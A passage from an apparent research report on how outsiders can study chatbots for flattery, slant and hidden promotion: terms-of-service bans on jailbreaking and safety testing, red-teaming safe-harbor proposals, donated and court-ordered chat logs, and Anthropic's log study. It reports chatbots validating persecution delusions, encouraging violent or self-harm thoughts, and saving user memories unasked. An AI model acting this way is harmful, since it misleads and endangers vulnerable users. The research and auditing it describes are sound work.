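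The harm from hidden promotion is easier to estimate because it is partly financial. At the midpoints of the price ranges in the flight test, the sponsored ticket cost $750 more. If a chatbot recommended it to 47% of users, one in ten of those users followed the advice, and an unsponsored chatbot would never have suggested it, the average loss would be 0.47 × 0.10 × $750, or about $35 per user. Outsiders can check the fares and test the recommendations, and experiments like the bookshop one can estimate how many people follow them. The company would still have to reveal how many users got the recommendation, but a court or regulator can demand purchase records.

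## Terms of service, account bans and safe-harbor proposals

Most chatbot tests require an account, which the company under investigation can close. Posing as a lonely teenager, automating hundreds of conversations or pressing a chatbot to answer after it refuses can all break the company's terms of service.

### What the terms forbid

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require accurate registration details and prohibit extracting output automatically or bypassing safety measures. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, also prohibit "unsolicited safety testing". OpenAI does not define the phrase, and the same page allows research, evaluation and benchmarking within limits. A tester can't tell whether asking ChatGPT for shopping advice to look for hidden promotion would count. The ban is probably not new, because the *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) does not list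 it among the changes.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) limit accounts to adults, require correct account details and allow automated access only with an API key or Anthropic's explicit permission. They also prohibit conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to detriment "of any type, including reputational harms". Read literally, that could cover almost any investigation that finds something wrong with Claude. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also bans jailbreaking (getting a model to produce output its safeguards are meant to block) without prior authorization.

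| What the tester does | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Registers with a false name or age | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Runs the app with a script | Prohibited | Prohibited without permission |
| Asks for self-harm methods in character | Arguably prohibited | Prohibited |
| Tries to get round a refusal | Prohibited | Prohibited without authorization |
| Asks ordinary questions by hand, under their own name | Allowed, unless it is "unsolicited safety testing" | Allowed |

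Some rules that seem to prohibit audits probably don't apply to them. Anthropic prohibits fake personas meant to mislead people, but an invented user who talks only to Claude doesn't mislead anyone. It also prohibits opening several accounts to avoid detection, get around safeguards or send forbidden requests. Two matched accounts that ask permitted questions would not obviously break that rule, though their registration details might break another.

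The bans on automation lead large studies to use the API, where companies expect scripts. But API results can differ from the app's, so researchers who want large samples of what ordinary users see must pay people to enter the messages by hand or break the rules. In early November 2026 OpenAI also began limiting how many paid accounts can share a device or payment card, according to *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. OpenAI was probably targeting resellers, but the limit would also hinder a tester who runs a dozen personas from one office.

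*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of other companies, including Google and Meta, also prohibited much research into ways of making models misbehave. Google's December 2024 policy on generative AI prohibited circumventing safety filters but let Google make exceptions for scientific work or substantial public benefit. At Character.AI the age rules matter most. In November 2025 the company stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats, so ParentsTogether's test, in which researchers posed as children, would no longer work in the same way.

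### Anthropic's rule against cruelty to Claude

In autumn 2026 Anthropic added a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, the policy took effect on 12 November. The rule has no exemption for testing, although the policy's section on hacking exempts authorized security research.

Anthropic has said that its ban on "abusive or cruel" behavior toward Claude is meant for extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose" (CBS News, *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*). *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) reports that the ban does not target legitimate testing and that the main penalty is for Claude to end the conversation. But the policy allows Anthropic to suspend or close an account over any suspected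 violation.

Undercover testers hide their purpose. For example, a tester might pose as a user and berate Claude for an hour to find out whether it starts to placate the user. An employee or automated filter reviewing that conversation would detect only the abuse. The tester could ask Anthropic for permission first, but that would warn the company about the test.

### Contract, computer-crime and copyright law

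A user who breaks the terms of service breaches a contract, but to win substantial damages, the company would normally have to show that the breach itself cost it money. That is difficult when the real damage came from accurate criticism. The wording can still frighten a freelance journalist. Anthropic's consumer terms, for example, make users who break them responsible for the company's losses and reasonable legal fees.

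American testers have also worried about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows prosecutions and civil suits for accessing a computer without authorization or beyond what is authorized. Two rulings have reduced this risk. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who looked up a licence plate for money had not broken this law, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his reason was improper. The Court did not decide whether a written rule alone, without a technical barrier, can put information off limits.

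*Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) is closer to chatbot testing. Researchers wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating accounts for invented job seekers, which the sites' terms prohibited. A federal court in Washington held that doing so would not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, though other courts need not follow that ruling. The legal risk is greater for someone who returns under a new name after a ban, because the company has already withdrawn its permission.

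In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Act. The policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, a company that runs programs for reporting security flaws (CyberScoop, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing researchers.

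Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts breaking technical protections on copyrighted works, including software. Researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption covering studies of AI bias and trustworthiness. The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner supported an exemption, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024). The Librarian of Congress refused the exemption in October 2024, on the Office's advice that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their platforms and not from Section 1201. The Librarian decides on exemptions every three years, so the next decision is due in 2027.

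That reasoning is mildly reassuring for a tester who only types questions into a chatbot and bypasses no technical protections. Klyman and colleagues had already warned that an exemption would not be enough, because researchers could still face claims under other laws. OpenAI has at least once described testing as hacking. When the New York Times sued it for copyright infringement, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case and alleged that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to get its evidence, as Longpre and colleagues note. OpenAI made this argument in its own defence, not as a claim against the newspaper, but a small newsroom's lawyer would still take note of it.

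### How social media companies treated researchers

The clearest cases of retaliation against outside researchers come from social media. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who ran New York University's Ad Observatory, a project in which volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the political ads Facebook showed them. Facebook said it was protecting privacy and cited its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. A Commission official replied publicly that the settlement did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research.

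That same summer AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Berlin, ended a project in which volunteers shared their Instagram feeds. The project had found signs that Instagram favoured pictures of people showing bare skin. AlgorithmWatch said it stopped because Facebook, which owned Instagram, had threatened more formal action. Facebook denied threatening to sue.

In July 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over its reports on hate speech, alleging that the group had broken X's terms by collecting posts automatically and had cost it tens of millions of dollars in advertising. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. The group later posed as 13-year-olds on ChatGPT.

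The dismissal is a useful precedent for anyone a company sues over accurate findings. But a lawsuit can discourage other researchers before any judge rules on it. Longpre and colleagues cite a November 2023 news report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying X for fear that its owner, Elon Musk, might sue them.

The Facebook and Instagram projects relied on volunteers who shared what they saw on their own screens. Researchers who want to learn what chatbots tell real users need the same kind of help, so these cases may be a better warning for them than for people who only run test accounts.

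### Bans by AI companies

Most documented actions by AI companies against outside researchers are account suspensions. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research, most often by Midjourney, which makes an image generator. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check whether each suspension was reasonable. They describe one case, in which Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who showed that its image generator reproduced copyrighted images. It gave him no warning or explanation. He lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and blocks on his credit cards and email addresses made it hard to start again.

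A more recent ban stopped legitimate work by mistake. On 23 October 2026 a security researcher known as log4j announced that OpenAI had closed his account, which held about $500 of credit, for "cyber abuse". He had used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to examine the software in his own Samsung television. Eleven days later OpenAI restored the account and apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" it, according to 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026).

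That article attributes the ban to an automated system. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but VPNLab's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) reports that OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni called such blocks "mostly accidental" and blamed "difficult decision boundaries". A filter that wrongly flags television repair as hacking could also wrongly flag a tester playing a suicidal teenager as someone seeking forbidden material.

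An eleven-day ban could ruin a study that depends on an account's history, such as the Youth AI Safety Institute's test of parental alerts. If OpenAI closed an account halfway through, the testers would have to start again, perhaps after the model had changed.

The user in the log4j case was studying a television, not ChatGPT, so his case is not evidence that OpenAI punishes research on persuasion. Many other users reported sudden account closures on 8 November. According to 机器之心, they included people who had resold or shared accounts and some who said they had done nothing unusual, and OpenAI had not explained the closures. None of these cases involved a researcher studying flattery, political slant or hidden promotion, and none led to a lawsuit against a researcher.

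People who reverse engineer things can switch to a model they run themselves, which Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, sees as the future of the hobby. Someone investigating ChatGPT can't switch, because they need to test ChatGPT itself. Longpre and colleagues noticed a similar effect among AI researchers, who did much of their work on Meta's Llama models, partly because anyone could download them and had no account to lose. Harms in a closed app with far more users could therefore get less attention than they deserve.

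Fear of bans is harder to measure than bans. Longpre et al. report, based on discussions among themselves and with colleagues, that researchers delay work, choose milder topics or share results only with friends. They admit that their sample is imperfect because it leaves out people who were too worried to start. The evidence also comes from people who were campaigning for more protection. They described OpenAI's enforcement at the time as often lax.

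### Access by invitation

Companies invite some outsiders to test their models. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI selects the members of its red-teaming network (people who deliberately look for failures) and decides which of them to use for each project, with some contributing as little as five to ten hours a year. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how, in November 2026, the company began hosting four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

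Anthropic has programs that adjust Claude's safeguards for approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Its usage policy mentions no similar program for people who want to pose as delusional or suicidal users. Anyone who thinks an answer is biased or harmful can email Anthropic or press the thumbs-down button.

A company that chooses its own examiners can leave out its harshest critics without explaining why. Longpre and colleagues had the impression that knowing OpenAI employees improved an applicant's chances, and applicants without such contacts sometimes got no reply.

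### The 2024 safe-harbor proposal

A safe harbor is a promise or law that protects people who follow agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for a legal safe harbor, which would be a promise not to sue good-faith researchers, and a technical one, which would be a promise not to suspend their accounts. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), and avoid harming users or accessing other people's data.

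The value of both promises depends on who judges good faith. Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbors for security research but reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so a company embarrassed by a report could decide that the researcher had not. Under the proposed legal safe harbor, the company's decision would not be final, and researchers could justify their conduct in court afterwards.

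Decisions about account bans need to be faster. Universities or non-profit organisations could approve researchers in advance and give them traceable API keys. The University of Michigan had already acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's user data. Alternatively, companies could suspend accounts as before but give researchers a transparent appeal, ideally with independent reviewers.

Appealing a ban suits tests for unreported harms better than giving researchers their own API keys, because a company that knows which keys belong to researchers could give them better answers than it gives customers. API keys also don't give access to the ordinary app. But researchers can appeal only after they are banned, so an appeal would need to take hours rather than weeks.

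After reading an early draft of the safe-harbor proposal, OpenAI extended its own safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". This was a real concession, but its scope was unclear. The word "academic" may exclude journalists and advocacy groups, and the extension is hard to reconcile with the current ban on unsolicited safety testing. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, allowed stress testing of its API but made no explicit legal promise, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which published a summary of the proposal.

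More than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter supporting the idea. Almost a year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief by several of the same authors, still reported that none of the seven companies in their study offered comprehensive protection. Klyman and colleagues write that several companies had said they would not change their policies until the government required it.

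### Later proposals and pending law

In March 2025 Longpre, Klyman and others published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which borrows from software security. It proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, company programs that accept these reports and protect the people who send them, and a central body that passes each report to every developer it might concern. Sharing reports could help with sycophancy because different companies' models can have the same fault. Reporters found this when they tried parts of Allan Brooks's transcript on Claude and Gemini.

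HackerOne (2026) turned part of this idea into a text that companies can adopt. A company that signs its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, not to sue, to make limited exceptions to its terms, and to support researchers if someone else sues them. HackerOne's January 2026 announcement listed Anthropic among its customers but named no company that had adopted the safe harbor. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI answered CyberScoop's request for comment.

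These promises are voluntary, and a company can withdraw them. In the United States, the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would create a safe harbor in law, but for research on social media. Klyman and colleagues concluded that it probably left out generative AI and asked Congress to add it. (European law also gives some researchers access to data from large platforms, which is a separate right.)

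### Cover for misuse

One objection is that criminals could claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the legal protection depends on what someone did, judged afterwards. It would not cover a person who used a chatbot to plan a fraud, because that person would have broken the law and the disclosure rules. Klyman and colleagues go too far when they write that safety testing brings no additional risk, on the grounds that hostile governments will find the flaws anyway. A published method for getting round a safeguard can help people who would not have found it themselves.

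The reply works better for lawsuits than for account bans. A court can examine a researcher's notes and publications months later, while a company has to decide during the conversation whether to stop someone who is asking about suicide methods. If it mistakes a user in danger for a tester, it could fail to help that user. A sensible technical safe harbor would therefore protect only the tester's account and let the chatbot refuse or offer help as usual. Testers would lose nothing, because the test is meant to record that response.

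Much research on subtle persuasion carries little risk of misuse. A tester who asks Claude about immigration or ChatGPT about running shoes gets nothing useful to a criminal. Companies could safely protect such tests before settling the harder cases involving weapons or hacking.

### Whether flattery counts as a flaw

Rules written for security vulnerabilities are poorly suited to testing chatbots for persuasion. A security researcher can prove that a vulnerability exists by exploiting it once. Anthropic's disclosure policy accordingly limits testers to what is "minimally required" to prove a vulnerability, CyberScoop reports. Testing for flattery or slant requires far more than one reply.

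Confidentiality periods are also harder to justify for harms such as flattery than for security holes. Waiting 90 days gives a company time to close a security hole before attackers learn of it. Attackers can't make similar use of the news that a chatbot flatters its users, so the wait would leave those users unwarned for three months. The company might also have replaced the model by then.

Longpre and colleagues wanted their safe harbors to cover any flaw in a system, including undesirable output that a company's usage policy prohibits. But usage policies mostly concern what users ask for, and receiving excessive praise doesn't violate them. Hidden promotion is even harder to cover, because a company that earns money from recommending a sponsor's flights may think the product is working properly. HackerOne's version covers unexpected behaviour, but the company could argue that it expected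 the promotion. To cover these harms, a safe harbor would have to protect research into a chatbot's effects on users whether or not the company considers those effects a fault.

### What a safe harbor leaves closed

Even a generous safe harbor would protect only research on the tester's own conversations. The rules Longpre and colleagues propose forbid researchers from intentionally accessing other people's data, and require anyone who comes across it to stop, report the leak and delete every copy. This is reasonable, since few users would want a stranger to read what they told a chatbot about their marriage.

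Even with full protection from lawsuits and bans, a third party would still need users or OpenAI to share conversations before it could learn what ChatGPT had written to real people.

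## Conversations that users donate or make public

Users can hand over conversations that a company would not release. ChatGPT lets people download their whole history, and Allan Brooks used this feature to give reporters more than 3,000 pages. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Researchers usually recruit donors through websites that pay people to take part in studies, and pay them extra for their chats. For some apps, researchers write a browser extension to export the conversations. Some users publish conversations through share links. A court can also order a company to produce logs without asking the users.

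| Source | Who chooses the conversations | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Full account history | The user, who decides only whether to donate | People who decline, and chats they deleted |
| Selected chats | The user, one conversation at a time | Whatever the user would rather keep private |
| Share links | The user, usually for some other purpose | Nearly all private conversations |
| Court order | A judge, after the lawyers argue | Users' identities, and permission to publish |

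People can donate their conversations even if they think nothing went wrong. The reader in the bookshop could donate her chat history while still pleased with her novel, and a researcher could notice the lopsided praise.

### Nineteen harmed users

Some researchers have instead looked for people who already knew that a chatbot had harmed them. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 such people, some of whom had already told their stories to the press. They collected the logs through an online survey and the Human Line Project, which had identifying details removed first. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o.

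The researchers read samples of the logs and wrote 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to be conscious. They couldn't read every message, so they had a Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, score from 0 to 10 how well each message fitted each code. A score of at least seven counted as a match for most codes, and at least nine for self-harm and violence.

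They checked Gemini against human raters on 560 messages. It agreed with the majority of raters 78% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.566, close to the raters' 0.613 with each other on a similar measure. But agreement was poor on some codes. For whether the chatbot had misrepresented its abilities, kappa was 0.08, barely better than chance. Two researchers also read all 133 messages that Gemini had flagged for violent thoughts and confirmed only 82. The percentages for individual codes are therefore rough unless a person has checked them.

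More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, although the figure in a caption of the same paper is more than 70%. The category is broad and includes summarising what the user has just said, which chatbots did in 36.3% of messages and which a good listener might do too. More worryingly, in 37.5% of messages the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had grand significance.

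Conversations went on more than twice as long after either side declared romantic interest as they did after other messages at a similar point. They went on more than 50% longer after the chatbot implied that it was sentient. A user who is already absorbed is more likely both to declare romantic interest and to keep typing, so this doesn't show that the declarations kept people talking.

The replies to users in crisis are more useful evidence, because even a rare dangerous reply is a failure. Within three messages of a user expressing violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases and discouraged violence in 17%. (One passage gives 17% as the share encouraged, probably a mix-up of the two figures.) After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about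 10%.

None of these figures is a rate for ChatGPT users in general, because Moore and colleagues looked for people who reported harm and then dropped logs that showed no sign of delusion. They had no comparison group, so nobody can tell from their data whether chatbots flatter satisfied users just as often. They acknowledge that many of their codes also fit ordinary conversations. Since they published their annotation tool, another team could run it on ordinary users' chat histories and find out which behaviours are more common in the harmful conversations.

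### Ordinary users' histories

Researchers now have several collections of such histories. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) draws on 138,231 conversations donated by 300 people, who used their GDPR right of access and received $5 each. About half lived in the United States and could take part because ChatGPT's export feature also works outside Europe. All had at least 100 conversations, so the sample leaves out casual users.

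The average history covered almost two years, which is long enough to show gradual change. Early on, users took up at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions in about 11% of conversations, and by the end they did so in almost 50%. A user could easily miss a change that slow. The change isn't necessarily harmful, since the suggestion may only have been to turn a list into a table, but it means ChatGPT had more influence over where conversations went.

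Donors could earn another dollar by adding the list of replies they had rated. A third party with that file could look for bad advice that users had given a thumbs-up, a task otherwise left to the company's staff.

The largest of these collections comes from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, where 1,252 people donated 202,590 conversations. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, excluded the lightest users and studied ChatGPT's memory in the conversations of the remaining 1,057. OpenAI's documentation had described the older version of memory as something users controlled. Zaman and Hoque took each fact that ChatGPT had saved and searched the user's preceding message for a request such as "remember this", in several languages and allowing for typing errors. They found no request for more than 95% of the saved facts. The search may have missed some requests that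 were worded differently, but probably not enough to change the conclusion. Most users would never have checked this, and an outsider could not have checked it with test accounts alone, because those don't show what ChatGPT saves about real people.

Donated chats can also show how a companion app treats users who are upset. For *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), Chu, Wu and colleagues started with 553 transcripts from Replika and Character.AI users but could use only 145, because many were too short or were role-play unconnected to the user's life. They added 386 transcripts from 110 people who talked every week for four weeks with a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. They estimated how likely each chatbot was to respond in a given way to a given kind of message.

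GPT-4.1 tended to give distressed users advice, while Replika asked questions and offered warmth. Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions, a change that a test lasting one conversation would have missed. The comparison between apps is less certain. Replika and Character.AI users chose which transcripts to share, so Chu and colleagues treat the contrasts as differences between datasets, not only between products. The AI model that labelled the replies also missed roughly two-thirds of those that human raters classed as pushback, boundary-setting or referral to outside help.

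### How donors differ from other users

People who share their chats may differ from those who refuse in ways that affect the results. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) could measure some of these differences because they surveyed 1,131 American Character.AI users before offering them $20 for their chats. Donors had to install a browser extension, and they could choose which conversations to share and black out parts of them. Only 237 people, about one in five, donated.

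Donors had used the app for longer and told its chatbots more about themselves. They were also more likely to be single and had lower well-being. With these differences taken into account, they used the app less intensively than people who refused. (The paper's supplementary text says they used it more intensively, but its table shows the opposite.)

Differences like these can distort an estimate of harm badly. Suppose a share p of all users have a harmful conversation in their history, and those users are k times as likely as others to donate. The share of donated histories with a harmful conversation is then

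kp / (kp + 1 − p)

If 2% of users have been harmed and they are half as likely as other users to donate their chat histories, researchers will find harm in about 1% of the donated histories. If harmed users are three times as likely to donate, perhaps because they want someone to investigate, researchers will find it in 5.8%. Collecting more histories in the same way would not bring either figure closer to 2%.

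Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for this with a Heckman selection model. The model first estimates each person's probability of donating from facts known about everyone, in this case age, gender, relationship status and time on the app. Someone who donated despite a low probability presumably had a reason that nobody measured. The model therefore adds a term to the main analysis that is larger for unlikely donors and adjusts the results if the unmeasured reasons are related to well-being. After the correction, donors with a larger share of companionship conversations still had lower well-being, though this may be because lonely people seek more companionship.

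The correction works best when researchers know something that affects whether people donate but not their well-being. All the facts in Zhang and colleagues' donation model also appear in their model of well-being, so their correction is weaker and depends heavily on assumptions about the shape of the statistical distributions. Future studies could solve this by randomly offering some people $10 and others $30 to donate. The offer would change who donates but should have nothing to do with how lonely people were beforehand.

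Researchers can use even a biased set of logs to correct what people say about themselves. Only 11.8% of those surveyed gave companionship as their main reason for using Character.AI, yet romantic or intimate role-play appeared in 68% of the donated sessions. Some of that was surely just play, but a survey alone would not have shown how common it was.

### Conversations shared by link

Researchers can collect conversations that users have already published instead of recruiting participants. In 2025 the Washington Post analysed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had created share links for and the Internet Archive had later preserved, according to beSpacific's *We analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. Here’s what people really use it for*. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Has Problems Saying No* reports that ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no", and that about 17,500 of its replies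 affirmed what the user believed.

That suggests sycophancy but doesn't measure it, because many questions deserve a yes, particularly when people ask a chatbot to confirm something they have already half worked out. A tester could learn more by reversing a sample of the questions and checking whether ChatGPT agrees with both versions. The collection also probably overrepresents replies that users liked, since people share conversations because they are funny, useful or flattering.

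### The cost to privacy

According to Slashdot, the Post acknowledged that some people may not have known their shared chats would be preserved in public. Tran, Lu and colleagues describe two worse cases in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. ShareGPT, an open collection of ChatGPT conversations, was withdrawn because it contained users' social security numbers. In August 2025, researchers discovered that Google search results included shared ChatGPT conversations with passport numbers and medical records.

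Tran and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Nearly half had discussed their health with ChatGPT anyway. Each person also judged 30 hypothetical cases in which somebody received their chats. Consent, anonymity and the removal of personal details made sharing more acceptable. Whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company made no detectable difference, and neither did the purpose. A newsroom or university therefore can't assume that a good cause will make taking chats more acceptable to users.

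Removing names does not make a long chat history anonymous. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied the same 1,057 people as Zaman and Hoque. They removed messages in which users stated facts such as their age, gender or religion, then asked an AI model to guess each person's traits from the remaining messages. The model's F1 scores, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. The model relied on stereotypes and misidentified half of the women as men.

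A donor's occupation, her illness and a quarrel at work might identify her, even though knowing that she is a young Brazilian woman does not. Zaman and Hoque found personal health information in 21% of conversations. Chats about a marriage also describe a spouse who did not agree to the donation.

Researchers respond by keeping the data closed. Moore and colleagues will not release their logs in full, and Karnam and colleagues will delete theirs within three years of finishing the project. Both decisions are sensible, but they prevent outsiders from checking the data as Barenstein checked ProPublica's.

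### How donated logs could reveal a shift in opinion

Donated histories could help detect a diffuse shift in opinion if researchers combined them with repeated surveys of the donors. Users would agree to share a year of conversations and answer the same questions every month or two. If a user discussed immigration with ChatGPT in May, the researchers would have her opinions from April and June and the answers she read in between.

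Researchers would also need a comparison group. Donors who never discussed immigration would be a poor one, because people who ask about a subject may already be changing their minds about it. Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, so a better comparison could be made among people who asked similar questions, between those whose answers happened to lean left and those whose answers leaned right. This still wouldn't be a proper experiment, because the answers also depend on each user's wording and on what the chatbot remembers about them.

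None of the donation studies described here has done this. Zhang and colleagues surveyed well-being only once, so they could not track how it changed. But Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, showed that many donors will let researchers link their chats to other records. Of 767 people who had donated ChatGPT histories for an earlier study, 425 also shared records of the paid research studies they had completed on the website Prolific, and the team could use the records of 408.

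The main obstacle is recruiting enough people. Detecting an effect of 0.05 takes about 2,260 people per group when earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8. If one user in five agrees to donate, as in the Character.AI study, researchers would have to approach about 21,600 people to fill two groups. The actual number would be higher, since many donors would never raise the subject. At $20 each, the donations would cost about $90,000, not counting any payment for the surveys.

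Sehgal and colleagues also found that participants could distort such a study by using ChatGPT to answer its surveys. Their donors had used ChatGPT to help with 1% of their research submissions, and more than half of those submissions involved subjective or personal answers, such as attitudes. If 1% of the survey answers in one group came from ChatGPT and differed from the participants' real opinions by a full standard deviation, they would create a false shift of 0.01 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect the study was designed to find.

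Even without the opinion surveys, donated logs would let outsiders count the slanted answers donors read in a year instead of relying on donors' memories.

### Court-ordered logs

The largest set of real conversations known to have left OpenAI came from a copyright lawsuit by the New York Times and other publishers, who wanted to see whether ChatGPT reproduced their articles. On 7 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, according to the National Law Review. OpenAI had drawn them at random from December 2022 to November 2024, and they did not include conversations from business or API customers, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports.

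OpenAI (2025) objected that the order invaded the privacy of millions of people unconnected to the case. It said the publishers conceded that more than 99.99% of the conversations were unrelated to their claims, which would leave fewer than 2,000 of the 20 million. Judge Wang held that the rest could still bear on OpenAI's fair-use defence. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision, finding she had adequately balanced privacy against relevance, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI says it has complied, and gives its account of the case in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered it to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

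A random sample avoids the selection bias that comes from relying on volunteers, and this one is large enough to contain rare events. A failure that happens in one conversation in a million would appear about 20 times among 20 million conversations, but probably not at all among the 138,231 that Karnam and colleagues collected.

However, the publishers obtained the logs for a copyright case, and a standing protective order governs how the parties use such material, according to the National Law Review. Such orders normally limit use of the material to the lawsuit, so New York Times reporters who write about delusions probably can't search the logs for harmful conversations.

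The sample would also be poor for studying slow changes in one person. OpenAI had tens of billions of logs, so the court's sample included about one in a thousand or fewer. A user with 460 conversations, the average in Karnam and colleagues' study, would probably have none in it. The sample also stops in November 2024, so it contains nothing from the sycophantic update of April 2025 or the wave of delusions that reporters documented that year. OpenAI can search its own logs from those months without a court order.

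## What companies' own conversation logs show

Anthropic and OpenAI can search millions of private conversations without recruiting donors or going to court, and both have published some of what they found. But their logs contain only what people type to a chatbot, not what they do or believe after they close it.

### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential". A conversation had this potential if it could distort the user's beliefs about reality, if the user handed moral judgments over to Claude, or if the user let Claude make personal decisions or write personal messages.

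A small Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. It also summarised them, and software grouped similar summaries so that the researchers could see common patterns without reading anyone's chat.

In severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, citing ordinary coincidences as proof. It declared users' partners abusive or narcissistic. It also wrote users' romantic messages, chose the emojis and told them how many hours to wait before sending the next one. Users had usually asked for this. Anthropic emphasises that Claude was going along with people who gave up their own judgment, not pushing them in a particular direction.

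| What Claude could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened | Users' ratings where potential was moderate or severe | Users' ratings where it seemed to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | None found | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 | Above average | Below average |

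Each kind of severe potential therefore appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Software conversations made up about 40% of the total.

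A rate per conversation is a poor guide to how many people are affected. Karnam and colleagues' donors averaged 460 conversations each. If severe belief cases were spread evenly at one in 1,300 conversations, about 30% of people with that many conversations would have had at least one. The cases are surely concentrated in far fewer people, but the study did not link conversations by user, so it can't show how few.

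The ratings are also approximate. Opus 4.5 came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A grader that rated every conversation "mild" would meet that standard on all but the severe cases. The first filter discarded slightly more than one in ten conversations it should have kept.

### Why harmful conversations got good ratings

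The ratings in the table come from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of distortion, users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential above average. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across subject areas, so it does not arise merely because people give coding help a thumbs-down when the code fails.

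When a distortion seemed to have actually happened, ratings depended on its type. Users who had adopted a false belief and appeared to act on it still rated the conversation above average. In one group of about 50 such conversations, people had lost money, damaged relationships or got into legal trouble, and most still held the belief. Users who had sent a message that Claude wrote, or accepted a judgment that was not really their own, gave below-average ratings, and some wrote that the message "wasn't me".

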